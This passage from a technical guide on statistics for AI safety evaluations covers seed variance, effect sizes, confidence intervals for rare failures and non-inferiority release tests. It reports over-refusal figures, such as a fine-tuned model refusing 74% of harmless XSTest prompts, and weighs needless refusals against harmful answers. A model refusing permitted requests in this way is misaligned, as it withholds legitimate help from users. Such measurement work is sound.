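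The same distinction helps in reading studies that use one seed. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and they report a single training seed, 42. One version of the model refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%, and a change of seed is very unlikely to explain that increase. Another change to the data lowered refusals on a set of harmful political prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%, which they call "a small real cost".

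That drop of 4.2 points is harder to attribute to the data. When Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the last post-training stage of a one-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate varied across three seeds by between 2.8 and 7.6 points, depending on the test set. López-Ávila and colleagues found a change in the same direction in a second comparison, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Their model is also larger and may vary less. Training each version with a few more seeds would settle the question better than testing more prompts.

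### When retraining costs too much

Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain one of their models and about 30 to post-train it. At that rate, 72 pretraining runs would take nearly 54,000 GPU-hours. Few developers could therefore repeat pretraining often enough, even for small models.

Repeating only the post-training costs about one twenty-fifth as much per run as repeating the pretraining too. It works well when the old and new recipes start from the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training, as is the case for many safety changes. The developer can then claim that the new post-training produces safer models from that starting point. Judging by the variance shares in Chang's experiment, the standard deviation between post-training seeds was about 2.1 points, compared with 3.44 when the pretraining run also varied. Detecting a given difference would then take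 just over a third as many runs.

If the two recipes start from different pretrained models, even unlimited repeats of the post-training would leave an error of about 2.7 points in each recipe's average, because they wouldn't average out the random variation from pretraining.

Researchers can also estimate the spread from other runs. To check that their repeated pretraining runs were normal, Chang and colleagues pooled the variation in ordinary benchmark scores across all 25 data recipes, with three runs of each. If the spread is the same for every recipe, pooling that many runs narrows the 95% interval for the standard deviation to between 16% below and 24% above the estimate.

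Estimating the spread between runs of a large model from smaller models is risky. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models at each of three sizes. Average non-refusal rates spanned 5.9 points at 150 million parameters, 14.0 points at 300 million and 5.7 points at one billion. There is no trend here that a developer could extend to a larger model, although some of the smaller models came from runs with a longer training schedule, which may have affected their spread.

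The failure rate also matters. A standard error of 3.44 points on an average of 53% is about 6.5% of the rate. If the same proportion held for a model that fails on 1% of prompts, τ would be only 0.065 points, and two runs per recipe would be enough to detect the improvement in the example. But a low failure rate may depend on a few specific weaknesses, so one more or one fewer weakness in a run, by chance, could change the rate by a much larger proportion.

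Using a borrowed estimate of τ makes the stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't reduce it. With one run of each recipe, 2,000 prompts per model and a borrowed τ of 0.3 points, the standard error is √(0.30² + 0.42²), or 0.52 points. The 95% interval for the recipe's effect then runs from a worsening of 0.8 points to an improvement of 1.2 points. The upper end exceeds the largest possible improvement, which is 1.0 point because the starting rate is 1.0%.

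### Mixed-effects models

When a developer has several runs of each recipe, a mixed-effects model can analyse them together. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) recommend such models in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*. For a comparison of two recipes, the model could be

score = average + recipe effect + run effect + prompt effect + remainder

The recipe effect is a fixed effect, a specific quantity that the developer wants to know. The run and prompt effects are random effects, which the model treats as draws from larger populations of possible runs and prompts. It estimates how much the effects vary within each population. To test whether the recipe matters, the developer fits the model with and without the recipe effect and compares how well the two versions explain the data. If answers are labeled safe or unsafe, the developer uses a logistic version,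 which models the probability of an unsafe answer.

A statistical model needs to include a run effect to support a claim about recipes. The basic test in Hagmann and colleagues' work has a term for each test sentence but none for the run. A developer who applied it unchanged to 2,000 prompts would again count prompts instead of runs. If each recipe has only one run, no statistical model can separate the recipe effect from the run effect, because the two always occur together. A developer with a long series of versions can estimate the spread between runs from all of them together.

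Hagmann and colleagues' main example is a method for fine-tuning a model to summarise news articles. The original paper had reported the best of ten seeds. Hagmann and colleagues reran the method, and the best model trained with it scored 44.41 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 44.09 for the best model trained without it. But when they averaged over 30 runs that covered all the settings the original paper had considered, with five seeds for each, the method scored lower, at 42.21 compared with 44.15. The main cause was one setting, which accounted for between 8% and 28% of the variance, depending on the measure. Anyone making a claim about a training recipe therefore has to specify which settings are part of it.

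The seed accounted for less than 1% of the variance, which Hagmann and colleagues call negligible. But this is a share of the variance among scores for individual summaries, most of which comes from differences between the articles. On the word-overlap measure, the seed's 0.7% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between runs, more than three times the winning margin of 0.32. Differences between articles largely average out over a big test set, but the seed's effect shifts a run's whole average. A developer should therefore compare the spread between runs with the claimed improvement, not with the total variance.

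### The case for a claim about the checkpoint

It is often sensible to claim only that the new checkpoint is safer than the old one, not that the new training recipe is safer. Users interact with the released checkpoint, and a less safe model that another seed might have produced can't harm anyone if nobody trains it. Once the weights are fixed, the seed no longer adds uncertainty about how the model behaves. The developer can then test the improvement in the running example with 35,000 prompts per model instead of 72 training runs.

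A developer can take advantage of the variation between seeds by training several runs and choosing the safest. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, the safest of three runs will on average have a failure rate about 0.25 points below the recipe's average. That is more than the improvement in the example, and it requires no change to the recipe. Users benefit from this gain, but the developer needs fresh prompts to measure it, because the checkpoint that scores best in the first test was probably also lucky in that test. It would be a mistake to compare the best of three new runs with a single old run and attribute the difference to the new recipe.

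How long the gain lasts depends on how the developer trains the next version. In Chang's experiment, models built on the same pretrained weights failed on nearly the same prompts, so a version that continues from the released weights may keep much of the advantage or disadvantage they got by chance. For a version trained from scratch, the expected result is the recipe's average. A developer who plans to retrain from scratch, or who publishes a training method for others to use, therefore needs evidence about the recipe.

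Evidence about a checkpoint also stops applying when another checkpoint replaces it. Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming (a deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave), even when the data have not changed.

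## Effect sizes and confidence intervals for low failure rates

A developer who claims that a checkpoint or a training recipe is safer should also say how much safer it is, and how far off that estimate might be. The estimated size of a change is called an effect size. Researchers mainly use three effect sizes for failure rates, and when the rates are near zero, the same change can look trivial or dramatic depending on which one is used.

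### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Call the old model's failure rate *p*₁ and the new model's *p*₂. The risk difference is *p*₁ − *p*₂, so a positive number means an improvement. The risk ratio is *p*₂/*p*₁, and a ratio below 1 means an improvement. The odds ratio does the same with odds, the number of unsafe answers for every safe one:

odds ratio = [p₂/(1 − p₂)]/[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

| Change in failure rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
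| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% to 32% | 8 points | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.134% to 0.107% | 0.027 points | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row is the tenth run of the example. It removes the same share of failures as a cut from 40% to 32%, but the absolute difference in failure rate is about 300 times smaller.

When failures are rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal, because nearly every answer is safe and the odds of failure are close to the failure rate. The ratios differ more at failure rates as high as 40%, which can occur in jailbreak tests. If the rate falls from 40% to 32%, the odds ratio is 0.71, and a reader who mistook it for a risk ratio would think that failures had fallen by 29% instead of 20%.

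The risk ratio also depends on whether the developer counts failures or safe answers. In the running example, failures fell by 20%, but safe answers rose by only 0.2%, from 99.0% to 99.2%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting safe answers instead of failures only inverts it, from 0.80 to 1.25.

Paired comparisons have their own odds ratio, which is the number of prompts that the new model broke divided by the number that it fixed. It is easy to misread as a change in the failure rate because it leaves out the prompts on which both models failed. If the new model broke six prompts and fixed ten, and both models failed on another ten, the odds ratio is 0.60, but the failure rate fell by only a fifth.

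### Anthropic's harmless response rates

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports harmless response rates of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described this as a slight improvement, which is fair for a difference of 1.5 percentage points, but the risk ratio for failures is 0.45.

The table does not state whether the margins are 95% intervals or single standard errors. If they are 95% intervals and the errors in the two rates are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.29² + 0.43²), or 0.52 points. The 95% interval is then 0.97 to 2.01 points for the improvement and 0.34 to 0.60 for the risk ratio. If the margins are standard errors, the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.47 to 2.51 points. Both intervals for the improvement exclude zero, but the second is about twice as wide.

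A relative reduction can mislead when reported without the baseline rate. Anthropic reported, for example, that Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often in simulated conversations. That could mean a drop from 40% to 30%, or from 0.4% to 0.3%.

The card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 shows a change for the worse. The company tested each model through the API, the interface that software developers use, and again on the Claude.ai website, where a system prompt gives the model standing safety instructions. Converted to failure rates, the results are:

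| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Increase | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API, no system prompt | 2.54% (± 0.13%) | 3.66% (± 0.16%) | 1.12 points | 1.44 |
| Claude.ai | 1.21% (± 0.09%) | 1.46% (± 0.14%) | 0.25 points | 1.21 |

Anthropic called the API result "slightly below that of recent models". Opus 5 gave harmful answers 44% more often than Opus 4.8. If the margins are 95% intervals, both increases are too large for the choice of prompts and answers to explain. Anthropic traced the API gap mainly to requests about illegal substances and disordered eating, where the model occasionally gave too much practical detail.

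These figures can't be added to the earlier comparison. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 in English only and Opus 5 in seven languages, and it warns that it updates the tests between cards. Opus 5's failure rate of 3.66% therefore doesn't show that it fails three times as often as Opus 4.1.

Anthropic has reported further small declines since then. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, and the rate for Opus 5.5 was slightly lower than for Opus 5. Two more models followed in November, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi saw "some noticeable slippage" on some of the safeguards tests, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading rubric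 wrong. Words like "slightly" and "somewhat" are hard to interpret here because a small change in percentage points can be a large change in the number of failures.

### Which measure to use

A risk difference suits decisions about consequences because multiplying it by the number of harmful requests gives the number of harmful answers added or avoided. A fall of 0.2 percentage points means one fewer harmful answer for every 500 harmful requests.

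Differences also let a developer weigh one kind of error against another. On the API, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, down from 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Compared with the older model, it gave 1.12 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and 0.26 fewer needless refusals per 100 harmless ones. If users send more than about four such harmless requests for every harmful one, the refusals avoided outnumber the harmful answers added. The developer still has to decide how many needless refusals one harmful answer is worth, and the risk ratios (1.44 for harmful answers and 0.26 for needless refusals) would not help with that.

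A risk ratio is more useful than an absolute difference for comparing training methods. A method might remove a fifth of failures whether the starting rate is 1% or 0.1%, but no method can remove 0.2 percentage points from a rate of 0.1%. Ratios also multiply across runs, as in the ten-run example. However, a ratio measured on hard test prompts may not hold in ordinary traffic, and it moves towards 1 when the judge wrongly flags responses as failures.

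Odds ratios mostly come from logistic models, which estimate effects on the odds. A developer who uses such a model should convert the result back into failure rates before publishing it. Publishing the raw counts as well (20 of 2,000 and 16 of 2,000) lets readers calculate any other measure.

Standardized measures are less helpful. The best known, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of individual scores. Psychologists use it to compare studies that use different scales, and by convention they call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Failure rates are already on a common scale, and when failures are rare *d* is always tiny. It is 0.02 in the running example and 0.11 for the change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. Even a run that cut the failure rate from 1% to zero would have a *d* of only 0.14, which is below the threshold for a small effect. The measure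 makes more sense for a judge's ratings on an arbitrary scale.

### Intervals for the running example

The 95% interval for the risk difference of 0.2 points, as calculated earlier, runs from about −0.4 to +0.8. For the risk ratio, statisticians work with the logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. If the models fail *x*₁ and *x*₂ times on *n* prompts each, then

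SE of ln(ratio) = √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ − 2/n)

With 20 and 16 failures, the standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.334. Dividing and multiplying the risk ratio of 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.334), or 1.92, gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.54.

The number of prompts hardly affects the interval this formula gives. If the developer had found the same 20 and 16 failures on only 200 prompts per model, the interval would be 0.43 to 1.50. The precision of a ratio depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so relative changes become harder to measure as models get safer.

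The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 58% fall in failures to a 54% rise, though a fall of about 20% (a ratio of 0.80) fits them best. Values outside this range fit badly, so the developer has reasonable evidence that the failure rate did not double, but not that it stayed below 1.5 times its old level.

Dividing the ends of the difference interval by the old rate of 1.0% gives another range for the relative change, from a fall of 79% to a rise of 39%. This shortcut treats the 1.0% as exactly known, although it comes from only 20 failures. The ratio's own interval is therefore better for reporting relative change.

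In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that people often misread a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value. That interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval, which requires a prior.

Pairing narrows both intervals. If the new model passes ten prompts that the old one failed and fails six that the old one passed, the interval for the difference runs from −0.19 to +0.59 points, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.52 to 1.24. The estimates are still 0.2 points and 0.80, and the intervals still include the values for no change, 0 and 1.

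### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a comparison

Published tables often give an interval for each model but not for the difference between models. Readers then check whether the intervals overlap. In the running example they do, and the difference is not significant, but intervals can also overlap when the difference is significant.

If two models have the same margin, *m*, their intervals overlap when their scores are less than 2*m* apart. The margin for the difference is only √(*m*² + *m*²), or 1.41*m*, because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once. If the scores are between 1.41*m* and 2*m* apart, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant.

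Anthropic's table for Opus 5 contains such a case. On the API, Claude Sonnet 5 had a harmless response rate of 96.65% (± 0.15%) and Claude Fable 5 had 96.94% (± 0.21%). The upper end for Sonnet 5 is 96.80% and the lower end for Fable 5 is 96.73%, so the intervals overlap. The difference is 0.29 points with a margin of 0.26, which just excludes zero. (This again assumes 95% margins and independent errors.)

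Overlap between two models' intervals is even less informative when both are tested on the same prompts. Sharing prompts can make the margin of error for the difference much smaller without changing either model's own interval. Arawjo lists judging overlapping error bars by eye among the common practices that don't establish which model is best, and recommends intervals for the differences instead.

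The phrase "within the margin of error", which Anthropic used in the Opus 5.5 card to describe a slightly lower election-integrity score, is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the margin of error for one score or for the difference between two scores, which are not the same size.

If two intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, provided that the errors are independent or tend to go in the same direction. However, an overlap is not good evidence that there is no difference.

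### Interval methods near zero

The intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. They use the normal approximation, which relies on the averages of many independent measurements approximately following a bell curve (the central limit theorem). The approximation is poor when there are very few failures, because the curve is symmetrical but a failure rate can't go below zero.

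The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The developer draws 2,000 labels at random from the 2,000 observed, with repeats allowed, and calculates the failure rate. The developer does this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

Wilson's method, from 1927, asks which true rates are compatible with the result. It keeps every rate *p* for which

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

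The standard error here is calculated from the candidate rate, not the observed one, so it doesn't become zero when the observed rate is zero. The Clopper–Pearson method of 1934 also tests candidate rates, but it uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one, or the probability of one at least as high, is below 2.5%.

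The table shows the four 95% intervals for three possible results on 2,000 prompts.

| Method | 20 failures | 2 failures | No failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0.56% to 1.44% | −0.04% to 0.24% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0.60% to 1.45% | 0% to 0.25% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.65% to 1.54% | 0.03% to 0.36% | 0% to 0.19% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.61% to 1.54% | 0.01% to 0.36% | 0% to 0.18% |

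The choice of method hardly matters with 20 failures. With two, the first two methods give an upper limit a third lower than the others do, and the normal approximation includes negative rates, as it does whenever a test of this size finds one to three failures. With no failures, the first two methods give an interval of zero width, because every resample of 2,000 safe answers also contains no failures.

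The ranges reported in published tables sometimes include impossible values. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 with extended thinking refused 0.04% (± 0.10%) of harmless requests, a range that extends below zero. The Opus 5 card reports a score of 99% (± 2%) on long conversations about child safety on Claude.ai, a range that extends to 101%.

### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

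The bootstrap also had poor coverage, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. When questions came in related groups, clustered standard errors did not fully correct coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model on independent questions, and consider the normal approximation adequate for tests with thousands of questions.

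Arawjo's simulations, published in 2026, also concern small tests, mainly those with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals at these sizes and criticises the usual reliance on normal approximations. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods, partly because these extend easily to grouped questions and unusual scores, but Arawjo found that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail results performs worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo prefers intervals that cover the true value slightly more often than their nominal rate, whereas Bowyer and colleagues criticise Clopper–Pearson intervals for being too wide.

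For safety tests, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts. In the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, only about one simulated model in 100 had a failure rate of 1% or less. Exact calculations for the running example cover one such case. For the old model, with a true rate of 1.0% and 2,000 prompts, the normal approximation gives an interval that contains the true rate in about 95% of tests, as it should. But the interval lies entirely below the true rate in 3.8% of tests and entirely above it in 1.3%, so its errors usually make the model look too safe.

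After ten runs the true failure rate is 0.11%, and coverage on the same 2,000 prompts falls to about 88%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate come from tests with no failures. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both cover this rate about 98% of the time.

At even lower rates, Wilson intervals can miss the true rate too often. If the true rate is just under 0.009%, a test of 2,000 prompts usually finds no failures, but about 16% of the time it finds at least one, and the Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true rate. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, but their coverage never falls below 95% when the prompts are independent, so a developer who needs a guarantee for very rare failures may reasonably accept the extra width.

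In the running example, the choice of method has little effect on the confidence interval for the difference between the two models. The interval built from the two Wilson intervals is −0.41 to +0.82 percentage points, and the normal approximation gives −0.39 to +0.79.

### When a test finds no failures

A model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent prompts without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

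p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, for no failures in 2,000 prompts. The Clopper–Pearson bound in the table is higher, at 0.18%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for errors in each direction. Kaur's figure of 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% comes from the same one-sided calculation as the rule of three.

A test with no failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The model from the tenth run fails about once in 930 prompts but has a 12% chance of passing all 2,000. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 prompts, a developer would need 300,000 prompts without a failure. A single failure on the 2,000 prompts would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.15% to 0.24%, and two would raise it to 0.31%.

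In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 100% on single child-safety requests for four of the five models on the API, with no margin of error. The fifth, Sonnet 5, scored 99.95% (± 0.05%). The table doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate the missing margins.

The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent and that the judge recognises every failure. If the 2,000 prompts are 200 requests in ten versions each, and all the versions of a request always get the same label, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. If the prompts are independent but the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers, the bound rises from 0.15% to about 0.17%.

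### Estimating the probability of rare answers

Ordinary sampling is very inefficient for a prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, because a sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. Engineers have long estimated the rates of rare failures with importance sampling, which makes the failures happen more often in a simulation and then corrects the estimate for the increase.

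Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to language models. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model/probability under altered model]

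where *k* is the number of answers. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and that each of them was 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Its estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Checking only one answer per request can miss requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

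The method reduces only the noise from sampling answers. If a model's failures come from a few prompts on which it always fails, better answer sampling won't help the developer find those prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict how the model behaves with others. The method also requires the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer, which outside testers often can't get.

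Rare-event estimates can also be wrong without any obvious sign. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimation methods on models with only one to four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In each event, a particular word or symbol became the model's most likely next output, so the study did not measure harmful answers. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the rarest outputs often found none and so returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate because it treated parts of the model's internal activity as independent.

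Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, can be the product of six probabilities of one in ten, each much easier to estimate. Their method often beat the best alternative when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that tended to overestimate did better. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might therefore deliberately choose an estimate that is biased upward, although the bias could hide a small change between two versions.

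### Is an interval just another significance test?

A reader who only checks whether a confidence interval contains zero learns no more than a significance test would show. Bowyer and colleagues explain that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects "no difference" exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero. Both rest on the same assumptions, so both fail in small samples. If developers publish only the intervals that exclude zero, the published improvements will be exaggerated, just as they are when developers publish only significant results.

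The test and the interval are guaranteed to agree only when they use the same calculation. With four fixes and no breaks, the exact McNemar's test gave p = 0.125, but the normal approximation gives an interval from 0.004 to 0.396 points, which wrongly excludes zero. A developer who reports this interval beside the exact p-value will confuse readers.

Even so, an interval contains more information than the test because it gives the result of testing every possible difference, not only zero. Two non-significant results can have very different intervals. If two models are equally safe and fail on 0.9% of prompts, a test with two million prompts per model would typically give an interval of about 0.02 percentage points either side of zero, which rules out any change as large as the one in the example. The interval from 2,000 prompts is about 30 times as wide.

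In Anthropic's API tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% (± 9%) of conversations and Opus 4.8 in 61% (± 10%). Anthropic called their performance comparable overall. If the margins are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 points worse to 21 points better for Opus 5. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with either a large improvement or a modest decline. The developer should decide before seeing the data whether a 5-point decline would be acceptable.

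An interval is also useful when the value that matters is not zero. thezvi discusses an estimate that AI had sped up research progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. A test against a factor of 1, meaning no speed-up, would be highly significant but irrelevant, because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a factor of 2. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not reach that threshold, but thezvi objected that the interval includes 2, so the estimate does not rule out that the model reached it.

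## Testing that a new model is no worse than the old one

Developers train many new versions of a model to improve something other than safety, such as programming skills or running costs. For these versions, it may be enough to show that safety has not become appreciably worse. No amount of data can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, since a small enough difference will always be compatible with the results. A developer can instead choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in the failure rate it would accept, and test whether the data rule out a larger one. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the data.

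### Three release rules

Let *D̂* be the measured improvement, the old model's failure rate minus the new model's. It is negative if the new model failed more often. Let ε be the margin and SE the standard error of *D̂*. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules:

| Rule | Release the new model if |
| --- | --- |
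| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε |
| No detected harm | D̂ + z × SE ≥ −ε |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − z × SE ≥ −ε |

For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z* is 1.645.

The no-detected-harm rule and the non-inferiority rule differ only in whether the developer adds or subtracts an allowance for noise. Adding it to the measured change, as the no-detected-harm rule does, favors the new model when the result is uncertain. The non-inferiority rule subtracts it, so the new model passes only if its result would still be good enough after allowing for luck in the test. For the same measured change, noisier data make the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder.

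Suppose the margin is 0.2 percentage points and the true failure rate rises from 1.0% for the old model to 1.5% for the new one. The increase is well beyond the margin, so the developer should not release the new model. The table gives the approximate probability of releasing it anyway, if each model is tested on its own random set of prompts.

| Prompts per model | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
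| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 33% | 89% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 79% | 0.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.3% | 15% | below 0.01% |

A developer who follows the no-detected-harm rule is most likely to release this model after the smallest test. With a valid non-inferiority test, the probability of releasing a model that is worse by more than the margin is at most 5%, however few prompts the developer uses.

In the running example, the new model's measured improvement is 0.2 points. With a margin of 0.2 points, the new model passes the non-inferiority test if the lower bound on its improvement is above −0.2. If each model answers separate prompts, the bound is 0.2 − 1.645 × 0.30, or −0.29 points, and the new model fails. If both models answer the same prompts, and the new one corrects ten of the old one's failures and introduces six new ones, the standard error is 0.20 points, the bound is −0.13 and the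 new model passes. The same paired data are far too weak to show an improvement (p = 0.45). If the prompts come in related groups, the developer needs a standard error that allows for the grouping, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for such data.

The number of prompts needed for 80% power follows from the earlier sample-size formula, with the margin added to the true improvement, *D*:

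n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × V/(ε + D)²

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the models on one prompt. In the table, the old model fails on 1.0% of prompts. The columns for shared prompts assume that the two models' labels differ on 0.8% of them, as in the running example.

| Margin | Equally safe, separate prompts | Equally safe, shared prompts | New model at 0.8%, separate prompts | New model at 0.8%, shared prompts |
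| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | 122,000 | 49,000 | 12,300 | 5,500 |
| 0.2 points | 31,000 | 12,400 | 6,900 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 points | 4,900 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 1,000 |

With separate prompts, it takes 35,000 per model to show that the new model in the example is safer, but only 6,900 per model to show that it is not worse by more than 0.2 points. The second test needs fewer prompts mainly because the true improvement is 0.2 points above zero but 0.4 points above the margin, and partly because the test uses a one-sided threshold. If the models are equally safe, the true difference is only 0.2 points above the margin, and the developer needs 31,000 prompts per model.

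### Many categories and many candidates

An average score can hide a decline on one kind of request. A developer might therefore require the new model to pass in every category, such as violence, fraud and self-harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 categories and 512 examples in each. The new model's true score fell by 0.022 in one category, just beyond a margin of 0.02, and rose by 0.08 in all the others. The table shows how often this model was released under each rule in 20,000 trials.

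| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority (exact test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more categories because of a standard correction for multiple tests. To avoid false alarms, the simulated developer divided the 5% threshold by the number of categories, so it needed stronger evidence of harm to block a release. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need this correction because a model that is unsafe in one category can be released only if it passes that category's test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

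The decline in this simulation was barely larger than the margin, so releasing the model would have done little more harm than the developer had agreed to accept. But with 32 categories and the same settings, a developer using the no-detected-harm rule would still, about three-quarters of the time, release a model whose score had fallen by twice the margin in one category.

Requiring a pass in every category makes it harder for good models to get through. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a model that was 0.01 better in every category. The non-inferiority rule released it this often:

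| Examples per category | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A correction does become necessary when a developer tests several new models, since it may have dozens of checkpoints and release whichever one passes. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates on 2,048 examples each, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Each candidate had less than a 4% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced that rate to 3.0%.

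The developer can avoid that stricter threshold by choosing one candidate on a separate set of prompts and testing it once on fresh ones. If the candidate fails, adjusting it and retesting it on the same prompts is also a form of search. The candidates in the simulation had independent errors, but checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same prompts, so an uncorrected search among them would probably release a harmful one less than 97.5% of the time.

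### When the old model always wins

Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each digit as a category and set a margin of three percentage points. Each candidate blended the weights of an old model with those of a further-trained version. The procedure kept the old model in all ten attempts. In five of them, the further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, and the blends were also more accurate on average than the old model.

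The test had almost no power. Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used Hoeffding's bound, which assumes only that each paired difference lies between −1 and 1. With 36 images, the bound gives a margin of error of 41 points. To pass, a candidate would have had to be 38 points more accurate on every digit, which is impossible when the old model is already right more than 90% of the time. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

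For a margin of 0.2 points, Hoeffding's bound would require about 1.5 million prompts per category, compared with about 5,400 for the normal approximation with the overlap in the running example. Hoeffding's bound requires so many because it doesn't use the fact that two similar models give the same result on nearly every prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tests designed for paired labels may do better, but they did not change their test after seeing it fail.

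Keeping the old model by default can also be harmful. With 2,000 shared prompts and a margin of 0.2 points, the safer model in the running example would fail the non-inferiority test about 36% of the time, leaving users with the less safe one. That risk may be acceptable for an update that mainly saves money, but it is harder to justify if the new version also fixes a known safety problem.

### Equivalence tests

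A non-inferiority test rules out a large change for the worse. An equivalence test rules out a large change in either direction, which is useful when a change should leave the model's behaviour as it was. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), which came from studies of whether a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher chooses bounds of −Δ and +Δ and calculates

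t_L = (D̂ + Δ)/SE and t_U = (D̂ − Δ)/SE

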